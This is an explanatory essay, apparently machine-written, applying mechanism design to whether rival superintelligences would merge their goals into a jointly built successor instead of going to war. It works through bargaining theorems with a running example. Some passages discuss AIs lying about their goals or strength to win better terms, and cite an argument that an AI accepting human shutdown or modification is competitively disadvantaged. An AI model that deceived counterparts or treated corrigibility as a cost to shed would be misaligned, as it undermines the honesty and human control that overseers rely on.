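# Would rival superintelligences accept a merger if refusing meant war?

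## Mergers between AIs and the right to refuse them

A merger is a proposed way for AIs with different goals to settle a conflict without fighting. The AIs hand their resources to a single agent, usually a successor they build together, which pursues a compromise between their goals. The proposal mostly concerns superintelligences, systems far more capable than any human, which might understand software well enough to trust such an arrangement. The idea comes from thought experiments and is judged using tools from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested parties with private information to good joint decisions.

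Economists have proved that private information often prevents a fully efficient deal when each party may refuse. They have also designed rules that produce such a deal when no party may refuse. Between two superintelligences, though, refusing might mean a war that destroys both. If neither AI would ever choose that, the right to refuse might not prevent an efficient deal.

### Origins of the idea

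In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on superintelligence, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two AIs to two companies that can cooperate by trading or merging. If the companies trade, they bear the costs of haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds another, because the owners must keep managers from serving their own interests for as long as the company lasts.

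Dai argued that AIs could avoid ongoing supervision by building a third AI and giving it all their information and assets. The new AI would maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which are the numerical scores that agents give to outcomes and try to make as high as possible. They would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which seemed much easier than proving what code an existing rival is running. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until a single agent remained.

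Two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) described AIs that would refuse to merge. Two AIs find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units to it. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. On its own, each would try its combination and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance and expect 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units from a try, so it would leave the safe shut. Both AIs foresee this and stay separate. Goals that pay off only above some threshold create a similar obstacle to merging, and Dai noted that two AIs with such goals might both lose in a war that devastates them.

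One solution is for the AIs to bargain over a lottery instead of a fixed set of weights. Suppose that two AIs must divide something and each wants as much of it as possible. A successor that adds up their goals with fixed weights gives everything to the side with the larger weight, even if the difference is slight. If the AIs instead agree on odds and draw the weights at random, each side has a chance of getting everything. A lottery over goals does not help in the example of the safe, where the AIs disagree about a fact.

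Most versions of the proposal tie each AI's share to its power. *Values handshakes*, a page on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a story by the essayist Scott Alexander in which an AI that wants to make paperclips meets an alien AI that wants to make thumbtacks. If both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they can build a successor AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix instead of fighting. They save the resources they would have used for arms, and neither risks total defeat or a victory that leaves it too weak to survive an attack by a third party. They also avoid any scorched-earth strategy the loser might use, which in Alexander's story could include destroying the universe. A merger also improves on a peace treaty because the successor can use each resource for what it suits best. But the story assumes that both AIs know the odds and agree on them.

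In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge need no laws to keep the peace among themselves. People should therefore not expect AIs to preserve human law and property for the AIs' own convenience. Dai also argued that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that does not, which would put the controllable AI at a competitive disadvantage.

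A jointly built successor mainly solves the problem of enforcement. The AIs agree on a design, build it at a site that both can monitor, move their resources over gradually and then shut down. If they are neural networks, they might not need utility functions written out in code. It could be enough to find the parts of each network that rank outcomes and train the successor on a weighted average of the two. The AIs would still have to agree on terms, and each has information it would want to hide in that negotiation.

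### Why an AI might misreport its goals

If a rule turns stated goals into a compromise, a party can often gain by lying about its goals. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, showed how bad this can get in *Lying in negotiations*. Suppose X is honest and Y knows X's goals. Y picks its favourite of all the outcomes the rule could select for X and some possible partner, then claims to have the goals that would make the rule select it.

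A fallback that neither side can manipulate does not prevent a side from gaining by lying about its preferences. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, describes how a liar can understate the value of every acceptable outcome except its favourite, until the others appear worse than the fallback and only the favourite is left. When both sides do this, they usually end up at the fallback, which is bad for both if the fallback is war.

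Armstrong's liar needs to know the other side's preferences. Armstrong left open how much a side can gain by lying when neither knows the other's preferences. Mechanism design addresses that case by assuming that each side assigns probabilities to what the other might prefer.

An AI might also misstate its strength. A secret weapon is a reason to demand a larger share, but an AI that reveals the weapon to prove it exists may lose the advantage. The obvious remedy, which Armstrong lists among others, is to inspect the other party's code and history. This may work far better between AIs than between people, and if two AIs could read each other completely, neither would have any private information. But each would have to let a rival inspect it before they had a deal, and an AI that believes it is ahead has a reason to refuse. Agreement is therefore hard to reach when each AI knows something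 the other cannot check.

### A resource that two AIs want

Suppose AI A controls a resource worth s to A and b to another AI, B. Only A knows s, and only B knows b. Each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. This is economists' standard case of a seller and a buyer, with AIs in their places. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), which explains that year's economics prize, uses nearly the same case.

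An efficient merger gives the resource to whichever AI values it more. If s is 0.3 and b is 0.8, the successor uses the resource for B's goals, and the resource's value rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If the values are reversed, the successor keeps using it for A's goals. Averaged over all cases, the resource yields 1/2 if A always keeps it and 2/3 if it goes to whichever AI values it more, so an efficient merger adds 1/6.

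The AIs can also make transfers to each other. An AI's payoff is the value it gets from the resource, plus the transfers it receives, minus those it makes. This requires a currency that both AIs value at a constant rate, perhaps energy or computing power. The standard results depend on such a currency, but two AIs with very different goals may not have one.

### Mechanisms and honest reports

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what the parties report into a decision and a set of transfers between them. Here the decision is whose goals the resource will serve. A party's type is everything it knows privately that matters to the deal. In the example, the type is just s or b, but a fuller account would include each AI's strength in war.

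A mechanism is efficient if its decision always gives the largest total value, given everyone's true type. It is budget-balanced if the transfers sum to zero, so that no outsider pays in or takes money out. When people cannot agree, there is sometimes a government that could subsidise a deal, but two superintelligences that control most resources may have no outsider able to do this.

Incentive compatibility means that each party does best by reporting its type truthfully when the others do. Write x(s, b) for the probability that the resource goes to B when the reports are s and b, and t(s, b) for B's payment to A. For B, the condition is that for every true value b and every false report b′,

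E[b · x(s, b) − t(s, b)] ≥ E[b · x(s, b′) − t(s, b′)],

where E stands for the average over A's possible values. The left side is what B expects from honesty, and the right side is what it expects if it poses as b′. A faces the same condition with the roles reversed. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in the chapter *Mechanism Design*, also gives a stricter version, under which honesty is best even for a party that already knows the other reports. Green and Laffont proved in 1977 that no mechanism can in general combine the strict version with efficiency and budget balance, which is a good reason to work with the weaker one.

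A simple rule shows how an AI can gain by lying. The AI that reports the higher value gets the resource, and B pays A a fixed 1/4. The budget balances, and the decision is efficient if both AIs are honest. But B pays the same whatever it reports, so it can improve its chance of getting the resource by reporting 1. A has the same reason to exaggerate.

Superintelligences might invent far subtler negotiations than this, but the revelation principle covers those too. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism with the same outcome in which the parties report their types. Conitzer explains this by imagining an interface that takes in each party's true type and then plays the original game for that party as well as anyone could, so that nobody gains by deceiving it. Therefore, if no mechanism with honest reports can produce an outcome, no mechanism can, however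 intelligent the parties are. Roger Myerson, one of several economists who found the principle independently, described incentive constraints as part of the basic economic problem, alongside limited resources, in a lecture available online from the Nobel Prize (2018). The principle assumes perfectly strategic parties, which fits superintelligences better than it fits people.

### Agreeing before or after an AI knows its type

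A participation constraint, also called individual rationality, requires that a party expect at least as much from joining as from refusing. What a party expects depends on what it knows, so economists distinguish the ex ante stage, before a party knows its own type; the interim stage, when it knows only its own type; and the ex post stage, after all reports are known.

Suppose now that both AIs report honestly under the rule with the flat payment of 1/4, and that A keeps the resource if either refuses. Before either AI learns how much it values the resource, A expects to receive 1/4 and give up value of 1/6, while B expects to pay 1/4 and receive value of 1/3. Each expects to gain 1/12, so both would sign.

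At the interim stage, if B values the resource at 0.8, it gets the resource with probability 0.8, so it expects 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.39 and joins. If B values the resource at 0.3, it expects 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.25 = −0.16 and refuses. Ex post, even a B that values the resource at 0.8 may regret joining, because if A turns out to value it at 0.9, B has paid 0.25 without getting the resource.

Every type of A joins at the interim stage, because an A of type s receives 1/4 and expects to give up s(1 − s), which is never more than 1/4. A's critical type, the type that gains least or loses most by joining, is s = 1/2, which exactly breaks even. B's critical type is b = 0, which gives up 1/4 and gets nothing. Every type of A and B joins if these two critical types do.

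Whether a deal is possible at all can depend on when the parties commit to it. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, gave an example of a decision rule that is efficient given incentive constraints but that the parties might still unanimously reject. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, examined how the limits of contracting depend on when the parties commit to a mechanism. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) raises the same issue for a world with very advanced AI. It argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future, so parties who wait until they know more may lose them. A superintelligence about to merge presumably already knows what it wants, so the interim constraint is the one that matters for it.

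Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if A may keep the resource, no mechanism for this example can satisfy the interim participation constraint and also be efficient, incentive compatible and budget balanced. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism has the last three properties, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it as feasible only if participation is mandatory.

### What happens after a refusal

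No authority could force two superintelligences to take part in a merger mechanism, but a bad enough alternative might have the same effect. What a party expects to get if it refuses the mechanism is its disagreement payoff. In *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, Segal and Whinston let this payoff depend on the types of all the parties, because a refusal may set off a further contest whose result depends on those types.

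| After a refusal | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence: A keeps the resource | s | 0 |
| War with a winner: A wins with probability p | p · s, less A's cost of fighting | (1 − p) · b, less B's cost of fighting |
| Mutual destruction | 0 | 0 |

In a war with a winner, p may be private information, since an AI can know more than its rival about its own weapons. Mutual destruction removes that complication, along with A's reason to hold out. An A with a value of 0.9 gives up a great deal by merging if the alternative is coexistence, but nothing if the alternative is destruction. B's entry, however, is 0 in both cases. Does the threat of mutual destruction make every type of both AIs join?

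## Calculating what the right to refuse costs

Suppose that refusing the merger leads to coexistence. The theorem that rules out full efficiency in this case comes from Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) and rests on these assumptions:

- The two values are private and independent.
- Each value can lie anywhere in some range, with positive probability density throughout, and the two ranges overlap.
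- Payoffs are linear in transfers, so a unit of currency is always worth the same to a party.
- No outsider pays in.
- The participation constraint applies at the interim stage, when each party knows its own value.

Under these assumptions, no incentive-compatible mechanism is efficient. Because of the revelation principle, this holds for every bargaining procedure the parties could devise.

The obstacle is private information. *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups* (2023) starts with the case in which both values are public. There is then always a price at which the parties trade if and only if trading is efficient.

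### The proof in the running example

G(s) is what an A of type s expects to gain by merging instead of keeping the resource, and H(b) is what a B of type b expects to gain by merging. In an efficient merger, A gives the resource to B whenever b is above s. This happens with probability 1 − s for an A of type s and probability b for a B of type b.

If A is to have no reason to lie, G can change only so much from one type to the next. If an A that values the resource at 0.5 reports 0.6, it gets the same transfers as an A whose true value is 0.6 and gives up the resource with the same probability, 0.4, but loses 0.1 less when it does. The lie is worth G(0.6) + 0.04, so G(0.5), the value of reporting honestly, must be at least that large. Similarly, an A whose true value is 0.6 can report 0.5, which is worth G(0.5) − 0.05, so G(0.6) must be at least that large. G(0.5) must therefore exceed G(0.6)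 by at least 0.04 and at most 0.05.

The same argument works for any two types. As the types move closer together, the two limits meet, and G has to fall at the rate 1 − s as s rises. Adding up the changes between s and 1 gives

G(s) = G(1) + (1 − s)²/2.

B's gain has to rise at the rate b, the probability that B gets the resource, so

H(b) = H(0) + b²/2.

Honesty and efficiency determine everything else, so the choice of transfers can affect only G(1) and H(0), the gains of an A that values the resource at 1 and a B that values it at 0.

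Now average over all types. The average of (1 − s)²/2 is 1/6, and so is the average of b²/2, so together the AIs expect to gain G(1) + H(0) + 1/3. If the budget balances, one AI receives whatever the other pays, and their total gain is just the rise in the resource's value, which averages 1/6. Therefore

G(1) + H(0) = 1/6 − 1/3 = −1/6.

The right to refuse matters only at this point. It requires G(1) ≥ 0 and H(0) ≥ 0, because A can keep the resource and B can walk away. Two nonnegative numbers cannot add up to −1/6, so at least one of these two types refuses, and so do types close to it.

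These formulas do not apply to the flat payment of 1/4 in the previous section, because that rule rewarded lying. When honesty is in each AI's interest, the critical types are the version of A that most wants to keep the resource and the version of B that least wants to get it.

### Why the shortfall equals the whole gain

Every type would join if an outsider paid in 1/6, but the outsider would then have to pay as much as an efficient merger adds on average.

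Under one rule that uses an outsider, B gets the resource if b is higher than s. B then pays s, and A receives b. Neither AI's report affects the price it faces, so neither has a reason to lie. If s is 0.3 and b is 0.8, B pays 0.3, A receives 0.8 and the outsider supplies the missing 0.5. Each AI ends up 0.5 better off, although moving the resource from A to B raises its value by only 0.5.

Segal and Whinston proved that two parties need a subsidy of this size whenever refusal leads to a fixed outcome and each party has a type that could always refuse without any loss of efficiency. Here, those types are an A that values the resource at 1, which should keep it whatever B's value is, and a B that values it at 0, which should never get it. Merging with either type creates no gain, but each must still expect at least zero. For both AIs to report their values honestly, every other type must then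 expect at least the whole gain that its own participation makes possible. Together, the two AIs must therefore expect at least twice the gain that the merger produces, and the subsidy has to cover the difference.

McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, made the same point using informational rents, the profits parties can make because they could pretend to be other types. In an efficient mechanism, these rents together exceed the total gains from trade.

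A third AI with its own resources might act as the outsider, but it would need a reason to pay. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out how a broker would maximize its profit from the two parties. In the example, it would arrange a transfer only when b exceeded s by at least 1/2, which captures just half of the possible gain.

### What a voluntary merger can still achieve

The theorem rules out full efficiency, but the AIs can still reach many useful deals. In the example, the best mechanism that lets the AIs refuse transfers the resource to B only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4.

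In a simple game that produces this result, each AI names a price, and if B's price is higher, B gets the resource and pays the average of the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which A asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and B offers 2b/3 + 1/12, where s and b are the values A and B place on the resource. If those values are 0.3 and 0.8, A asks for 0.45 and B offers about 0.62, so they trade. If they are 0.5 and 0.6, A asks for about 0.58 and B offers about 0.48, so A keeps the resource even though B values it more.

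The AIs miss about 44 per cent of the worthwhile transfers this way. These are the least valuable ones, so the AIs still capture 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84 per cent.

A fixed price does nearly as well. If the AIs trade the resource at a price of 1/2 whenever both accept, they capture 75 per cent of the possible gain. McAfee proved that if the buyer's median value is above the seller's, any fixed price between the medians captures at least half of that gain. In McAfee's examples, the share lost was largest when there was little to gain.

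Liu, Qin and colleagues proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (2026) that the best voluntary mechanism captures at least half of the possible gain for every pair of independent distributions. They also constructed distributions for which its share is arbitrarily close to half. So if refusal means coexistence and the theorem's other assumptions hold, the right to refuse reduces what two AIs could gain from a merger by at most half.

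### Removing the assumptions one at a time

The proof uses participation only in its last line. Honesty and efficiency give the formulas for G and H, and a balanced budget then makes G(1) and H(0) add up to −1/6. Without a right to refuse, G(1) and H(0) can be any two numbers with that total, and the expected-externality mechanism produces such a pair. The last line uses zeros because refusal leads to coexistence, so the zeros would change if refusal led to something worse.

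The result also depends on A starting with the whole resource. Suppose each AI controls half, and the AI with the higher report gets everything and pays the other a third of its report. Each AI then does best by reporting its value honestly. An AI that values the resource at v expects 1/6 + v²/2 from joining and v/2 from refusing. The critical type is now 1/2, and it still gains 1/24, so every type joins. An AI that does not know whether it will be buying or selling has less reason to overstate or understate its value. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer proved in 1987 that evenly spread ownership can make full efficiency possible.

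Rival AIs would probably control different assets rather than equal shares of the same one. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, studied two parties and two different assets. If each party owns one asset, full efficiency is possible when the assets are complements (worth more together than the sum of their separate values) but impossible when they are substitutes (worth less together than that sum). The results reverse if one party owns both assets. An AI with power stations and an AI with chip factories might therefore merge efficiently, while two AIs with different sources of power might not if either source would be enough alone.

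Much also depends on payoffs being linear in transfers, which may not be true of AIs with very different goals. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2015) gives an example in which an object is worth more to a party that has more money. A party of type θ with m units of money has a payoff of m without the object and (1 + θ)m with it. Suppose that A, of type s, has the object and 60 units of money, and B, of type b, has 40 units. They put everything into one pot, which A wins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A expects 0.6 × (1 + s) × 100 = 60(1 + s), exactly what it had before. B expects 40(1 + b), compared with 40 if it refuses.

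Every type is willing to join, and neither AI has to report anything. The lottery is efficient in that no other arrangement would help one AI without hurting the other. It resembles the proposal that AIs draw the weights on their goals at random. Garratt and Pycia also proved that, for a broad class of payoffs that are not linear in money and do not depend too much on private information, efficient trade is possible for all but one initial division of the money.

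If the two values are correlated, each AI's report is evidence about the other's value. A mechanism can then charge B a fee that depends on A's report and is higher on average if B lies. McAfee and Reny (1992), in *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, found conditions under which correlation allows two parties to bargain efficiently. AIs that learned from similar data might have correlated values, but the fees can amount to large bets, and the AIs would have to be able to pay them.

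Gaps in the range of possible values sometimes help too. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, a seller values an object at 1 or 4 and a buyer values it at 0 or 3, with equal chances. A price of 2 is efficient because both accept it only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, which is the only case where they should trade. But if every value in between has even a tiny probability density, full efficiency is impossible again.

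Gaps between the possible values are not always enough to ensure efficient trade. *Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms* (Manea and Maskin, 2022) describes a similar case in which the seller's value could be 1/2 or 3 and the buyer's 1 or 4. If the values are 1/2 and 1, the parties should trade, but under the best voluntary mechanism they do so only 80 per cent of the time.

Manea and Maskin also examined whether destroying something could improve a mechanism. When there are gaps between the possible values, burning money or destroying the object never helps. Damaging the object can help, but only if the damage hurts some seller with a lower value more than it hurts the seller with the highest value. That lower-value seller then has less to gain by pretending to value the object more.

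Some remedies that work in ordinary markets would do little for two AIs. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a mechanism for many buyers and sellers that gives up at most one trade, the least valuable one. That loss is small in a large market, but two AIs may have only one trade to make. Allowing more time doesn't recover the lost gain either. McAfee cites a model by Ausubel and Deneckere in which the parties eventually trade whenever they should, but lose as much from the delay as they would have from the missed trades.

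Superintelligences might also reason about each other in ways economists do not usually assume. The standard proof of the impossibility result uses Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party correctly predicts how the other will behave given its type. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends the result to a wider class of assumptions about how parties behave.

### Avoiding war and reaching an efficient merger

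The theorem requires the ranges of values to overlap because, when they do, no single deal is acceptable to every type. Suppose instead that A never valued the resource at more than 0.4 and B never valued it at less than 0.6. The AIs could agree on a price of 0.5 without reporting their values, and the merger would be efficient. It would be common knowledge that this deal benefits both AIs, whatever their types, and the theorem would not apply.

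The threat of war can create this situation. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, studied two countries disputing something that can be divided. If both countries know the odds of victory, they can divide the prize in proportion to those odds. A country with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a private cost of 0.1 expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it prefers a guaranteed share of 0.6. This is the same bargain as the 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Each country would accept its share however low its cost was, so the bargain works even if both hide their costs of fighting.

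However, Fey and Ramsay proved that if the hidden costs of war can be as low as zero, any voluntary arrangement that always keeps the peace must give a country the same expected share whatever its cost is. If countries with low costs got more, countries with high costs would pretend to have low ones, since doing so would carry no risk of war. A fixed division is less reliable when each side's strength is hidden, because two sides that disagree about the odds may both expect to do better by fighting.

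In Fey and Ramsay's model, the countries gain only by avoiding the damage of war, because the prize is worth the same whichever country gets it. Two AIs could also gain by giving the resource to whichever values it more. Suppose that refusal means mutual destruction and that the AIs agree to take half of the resource each. A gets s/2 and B gets b/2, which is better than destruction for any AI that values the resource at all. They have peace without revealing how much they value the resource, but half of it goes to the AI that values it less.

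| Outcome | Average value of the resource |
|---|---|
| Mutual destruction | 0 |
| Equal division, or coexistence | 0.500 |
| Transfer at a fixed price of 1/2 if both accept | 0.625 |
| Best mechanism if A may refuse and keep the resource | 0.641 |
| Efficient merger | 0.667 |

Fear of destruction can therefore secure three quarters of the value of an efficient merger without any exchange of private information. To get all of the last quarter, the AIs must find out which of them values the resource more. If A controls the resource at the start, at least one type of AI must then accept a merger that it expects to leave it worse off than coexistence.

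## Building transfers that balance

Suppose A has to join the merger, even if it would do better under coexistence. The AIs still need transfers that reward honest reports and sum to zero, and economists found a general method for constructing these in the 1970s. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved that it works for any number of parties, and Kenneth Arrow published the same idea in 1979. Economists call it the expected-externality mechanism, or AGV after its three inventors. An externality is an effect that one party's choice has on another.

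### From reports to payments

First, both AIs report how much they value the resource, and the successor uses it for the goals of whichever AI reports the higher value.

It then credits each AI with the expected effect of its report on the other. If A reports s, B gets the resource only when b is above s. Averaged over all the values B might have, the decision is then worth this much to B:

∫ₛ¹ b db = (1 − s²)/2.

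A receives this amount as a credit. If A reports 0, B always gets the resource, which is worth 1/2 to B on average, so A's credit is 1/2. If A reports 1, B never gets the resource, so A gets no credit. By the same reasoning, B's credit is (1 − b²)/2.

Finally, each AI pays the other's credit. On balance A receives

(1 − s²)/2 − (1 − b²)/2 = (b² − s²)/2.

If this number is negative, A pays B instead. So whichever AI ends up with the resource pays the other AI half the difference between the squares of the two values.

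| s | b | Resource goes to | Payment | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's payoff under coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | B | B pays 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | B | B pays 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.525 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | B | B pays 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.545 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | A | A pays 0.325 | 0.575 | 0.325 | 0.9 |

The budget balances because one AI pays exactly what the other receives. With n parties, each party's credit is the total value that all the others can expect from the decision, given that party's report. The others split the cost of that credit equally. If gᵢ is the credit of party i, its net transfer is

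tᵢ = gᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) × (the sum of the other parties' credits).

When one party receives a credit, each of the other n − 1 parties pays 1/(n − 1) of it, so the transfers always sum to zero.

### Why honesty is best

A's payment towards B's credit depends only on B's report, so A can ignore it when choosing its own report. A's report affects only the value A gets from the resource and A's own credit. That credit equals the value B can expect, so the two amounts add up to the total value both AIs can expect from the decision. A therefore wants the decision with the largest total value. The mechanism chooses that decision if A reports its true value, so A has no reason to lie.

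The algebra also shows how much a lie costs. If an A with true value s reports r, it keeps the resource with probability r and expects

s·r + (1 − r²)/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + s²/2 − (s − r)²/2.

The 1/3 is the average of B's credit, which A has to pay. The last term is what A loses by lying. If A values the resource at 0.5, it loses 0.02 by claiming 0.7 and only 0.005 by claiming 0.6. A person might not notice such small losses, but a superintelligence presumably would.

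The previous section's rule, which involved an outsider, used the actual effect of each report. When B got the resource, A received b and B paid s. B could not pay A's b itself, because its payment would then rise with its own report and B would understate its value. AGV avoids this by using the average effect, so A's credit does not depend on B's report and B can pay it without changing its own incentives.

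However, this solution makes honesty best only for an AI that does not know the other's report. Suppose that s is 0.5 and A learns that B will report 0.8. Honesty would give A 0.195, but if A claimed slightly more than 0.8, it would keep a resource worth 0.5 to it and pay almost nothing. The AIs therefore have to submit their reports at the same time, or seal them so that neither can read the other's first. An AI that could accurately predict its rival's report could still cheat in the same way.

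### Which types lose

After averaging over the other's possible values, an A of type s expects 1/6 + s²/2 and a B of type b expects 1/6 + b²/2. The two formulas are the same because the mechanism does not depend on who controlled the resource at the start.

B gains at least 1/6 by joining, since it has nothing under coexistence. A has s under coexistence and expects 1/6 + s²/2 from joining, so it does at least as well by joining only if s is at most 1 − √(2/3), or about 0.18. Every A that values the resource more than this would refuse if it could. The critical type is s = 1, which loses 1/3 because it expects 2/3 instead of 1.

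B could pay A a lump sum, fixed in advance, for joining. Neither AI's report affects the sum, so honesty is still best, and the budget still balances. But the payment lowers B's payoff by as much as it raises A's. The next table lists the types that would refuse if they expected every type of the other AI to join.

| Lump sum from B to A | Types of A that refuse | Types of B that refuse |
|---|---|---|
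| 0 | s above 0.18 | none |
| 1/6 | s above 0.42 | none |
| 1/4 | s above 0.59 | b below 0.41 |
| 1/3 | none | b below 0.58 |

Every type of A will accept the merger for a lump sum of 1/3, but B's critical type, b = 0, can give up only 1/6. The difference of 1/6 is the deficit from the previous section.

More complicated transfers would not help. In *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet described every balanced, efficient and incentive-compatible mechanism for problems in which the decision varies smoothly with the reports. Each combines the AGV transfers with adjustments that sum to zero. A party's report cannot change its average adjustment, so to a party that knows only its own type, the adjustment is worth the same as a lump sum. In the running example the decision jumps from one AI to the other, but the formulas for G and H lead to the same conclusion.

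In a numerical example from the same work, two parties would each get zero under the status quo. For one pair of types, the efficient decision is worth 30 to the first party and 10 to the second. The first party also pays the second a net 43, so it ends at −13 while the second ends at 53. The first party was still right to join, because a party of its type gets 8.6 on average. When d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet raised some of the payoffs, the mechanism failed the interim constraint too. They thought it difficult even to guess when a balanced and efficient mechanism could meet that constraint. Myerson and Satterthwaite answered the question for trade four years later.

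### Committing before the types are known

A merger is more likely to work if the AIs can commit ex ante, before A learns s. At that stage, A expects 1/3 from the mechanism and 1/2 from coexistence, while B expects 1/3 from the mechanism and 0 from coexistence. The merger raises their combined expected payoff by 1/6, and any lump sum from B to A between 1/6 and 1/3 leaves both better off on average. With a lump sum of 1/4, each expects to gain 1/12. A flat payment of 1/4 would give the same expected gains, but only if the AIs reported honestly against their own interests.

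This result holds well beyond the example. An efficient decision creates at least as much total value as the status quo in every case, so a lump sum can always give each party a share of the average gain. *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms* (d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, 2004) notes that its results still hold under ex ante participation constraints. It regards the ex ante stage as the right one for agreements to reduce pollution, joint research ventures and contracts between firms and suppliers, where the parties often sign before they learn their costs. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) finds the same contrast for decisions about public goods, where mechanisms of this kind satisfy the ex ante constraint but fail the interim one.

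Even if a superintelligence knows its own goals, its makers might not. Two companies could agree, before training their systems, that the systems will later merge on set terms. An AI might also know its goals without knowing which resources will serve them, or how well it would do in a war. In either case, both sides must lack the information. If A has already learned that s is 0.9, it will compare the deal with 0.9, however little B knows.

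An early commitment also has to hold after the parties learn their types. With the lump sum of 1/4, an A that finds its value is above 0.59 will wish it had not signed, and so will a B that finds its value is below 0.41. At least one of them will want to leave in about 65 per cent of cases. The parties get the average gain only if something stops those who regret signing from leaving.

Forethought argues for early deals using the example of two great powers, each with a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power cares about the logarithm of what it controls, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal division would give each power 5,000. As one side pulls ahead, the expected benefit of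 a deal shrinks, and a side whose chance of winning exceeds about 92 per cent would no longer accept an equal division.

Most of the benefit in this example comes from insurance, which a fixed division provides without any reports, whereas AGV is designed to find out who values what. AGV's assumptions also conflict with the need for insurance. Insurance is worth a lot to a party only if extra resources matter less to it the more it has, but AGV assumes that an extra unit of currency is always worth the same. The standard proof therefore does not hold for the parties with the most to gain from an early deal.

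The main objection is that the deal would be hard to enforce. A party that becomes confident of winning alone has a strong reason to break it, and sanctions or damage to its reputation would do little to deter a party that expects to control nearly everything. Forethought suggests that rivals could jointly build an enforcer run by AI, or gradually combine functions until each depends on the other. Merging gradually could therefore help enforce the agreement to merge, but the rivals would have to start before either had pulled far ahead. The parties would also be promising resources they do not yet own, which nobody can hold in escrow.

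Parties may also commit too soon, signing away most of the future before they understand what it is worth. That would be a mistake, whereas insuring a house that never burns down is not, even if the owner regrets the premium. The risk seems especially high for makers who sign on behalf of AIs whose goals they cannot yet describe. Forethought considers capping the share of future resources that anyone may commit, perhaps at 10 per cent, and letting a later and wiser AI model cancel badly conceived deals. For a merger, the cancellation clause would have to be narrow. If the model could cancel a deal because A had turned out to value the resource highly, A would in effect regain its right to refuse.

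A deal with an end date limits the damage from a mistake. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources were worth. But if one side is stronger when the deal ends, it can demand better terms, and much of the original benefit is lost. Forethought still concludes that resource-sharing deals between major powers are the most promising kind of early agreement, though also the hardest to arrange.

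### Finding a currency

AGV requires "a commodity called money", in d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's words, which every party values at a constant rate and can pay without limit. Two AIs planning a merger would have to find something with these properties.

The AIs cannot use the disputed resource itself for these transfers. If they could only divide it or draw lots for it, an A that values it at 0.1 and an A that values it at 0.9 would both want the largest expected share, so they would rank all possible deals in the same order. No rule could then give one of them a reason to report something different from the other. The values s and b have meaning only when measured in a second good that the AIs would give up to get the resource.

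The AIs might make transfers using shares of the successor's other resources. If the successor also controls a stock of energy, B can transfer 0.275 to A by having the successor devote 0.275 more units to A's goals and 0.275 fewer to B's. These transfers balance automatically, because the shares always add up to the whole stock. But this works only if a unit of energy is worth the same to an AI whether it has a little or a lot, and if that value is not part of the AI's private information.

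Weight in the successor's goals is harder to use, because the side with the larger weight gets everything if both goals are linear. Raising A's weight from 30 to 40 per cent would then give A nothing, while raising it from 49 to 51 per cent would give it everything. Lottery odds work better for small transfers. An AI that maximises expected utility values each extra percentage point of probability of getting all the energy equally, even if its goals are not linear in energy. However, probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much an AI can transfer.

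Such limits can stop the mechanism from working. In the running example, B owes 1/2 when b is 1 and s is 0, and 3/4 if it has also promised a lump sum of 1/4. Suppose there is no lump sum and B has only 0.2 units of currency, so the mechanism lets it pay 0.2 whenever it owes more. If B values the resource at 0.8, it now does best to claim a value of 1. It often pays 0.2 with either report, and the higher one wins the resource more often. The lie raises B's expected payoff from about 0.53 to 0.62, and the resource sometimes goes to the AI that values it less.

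### Goals that are not linear in resources

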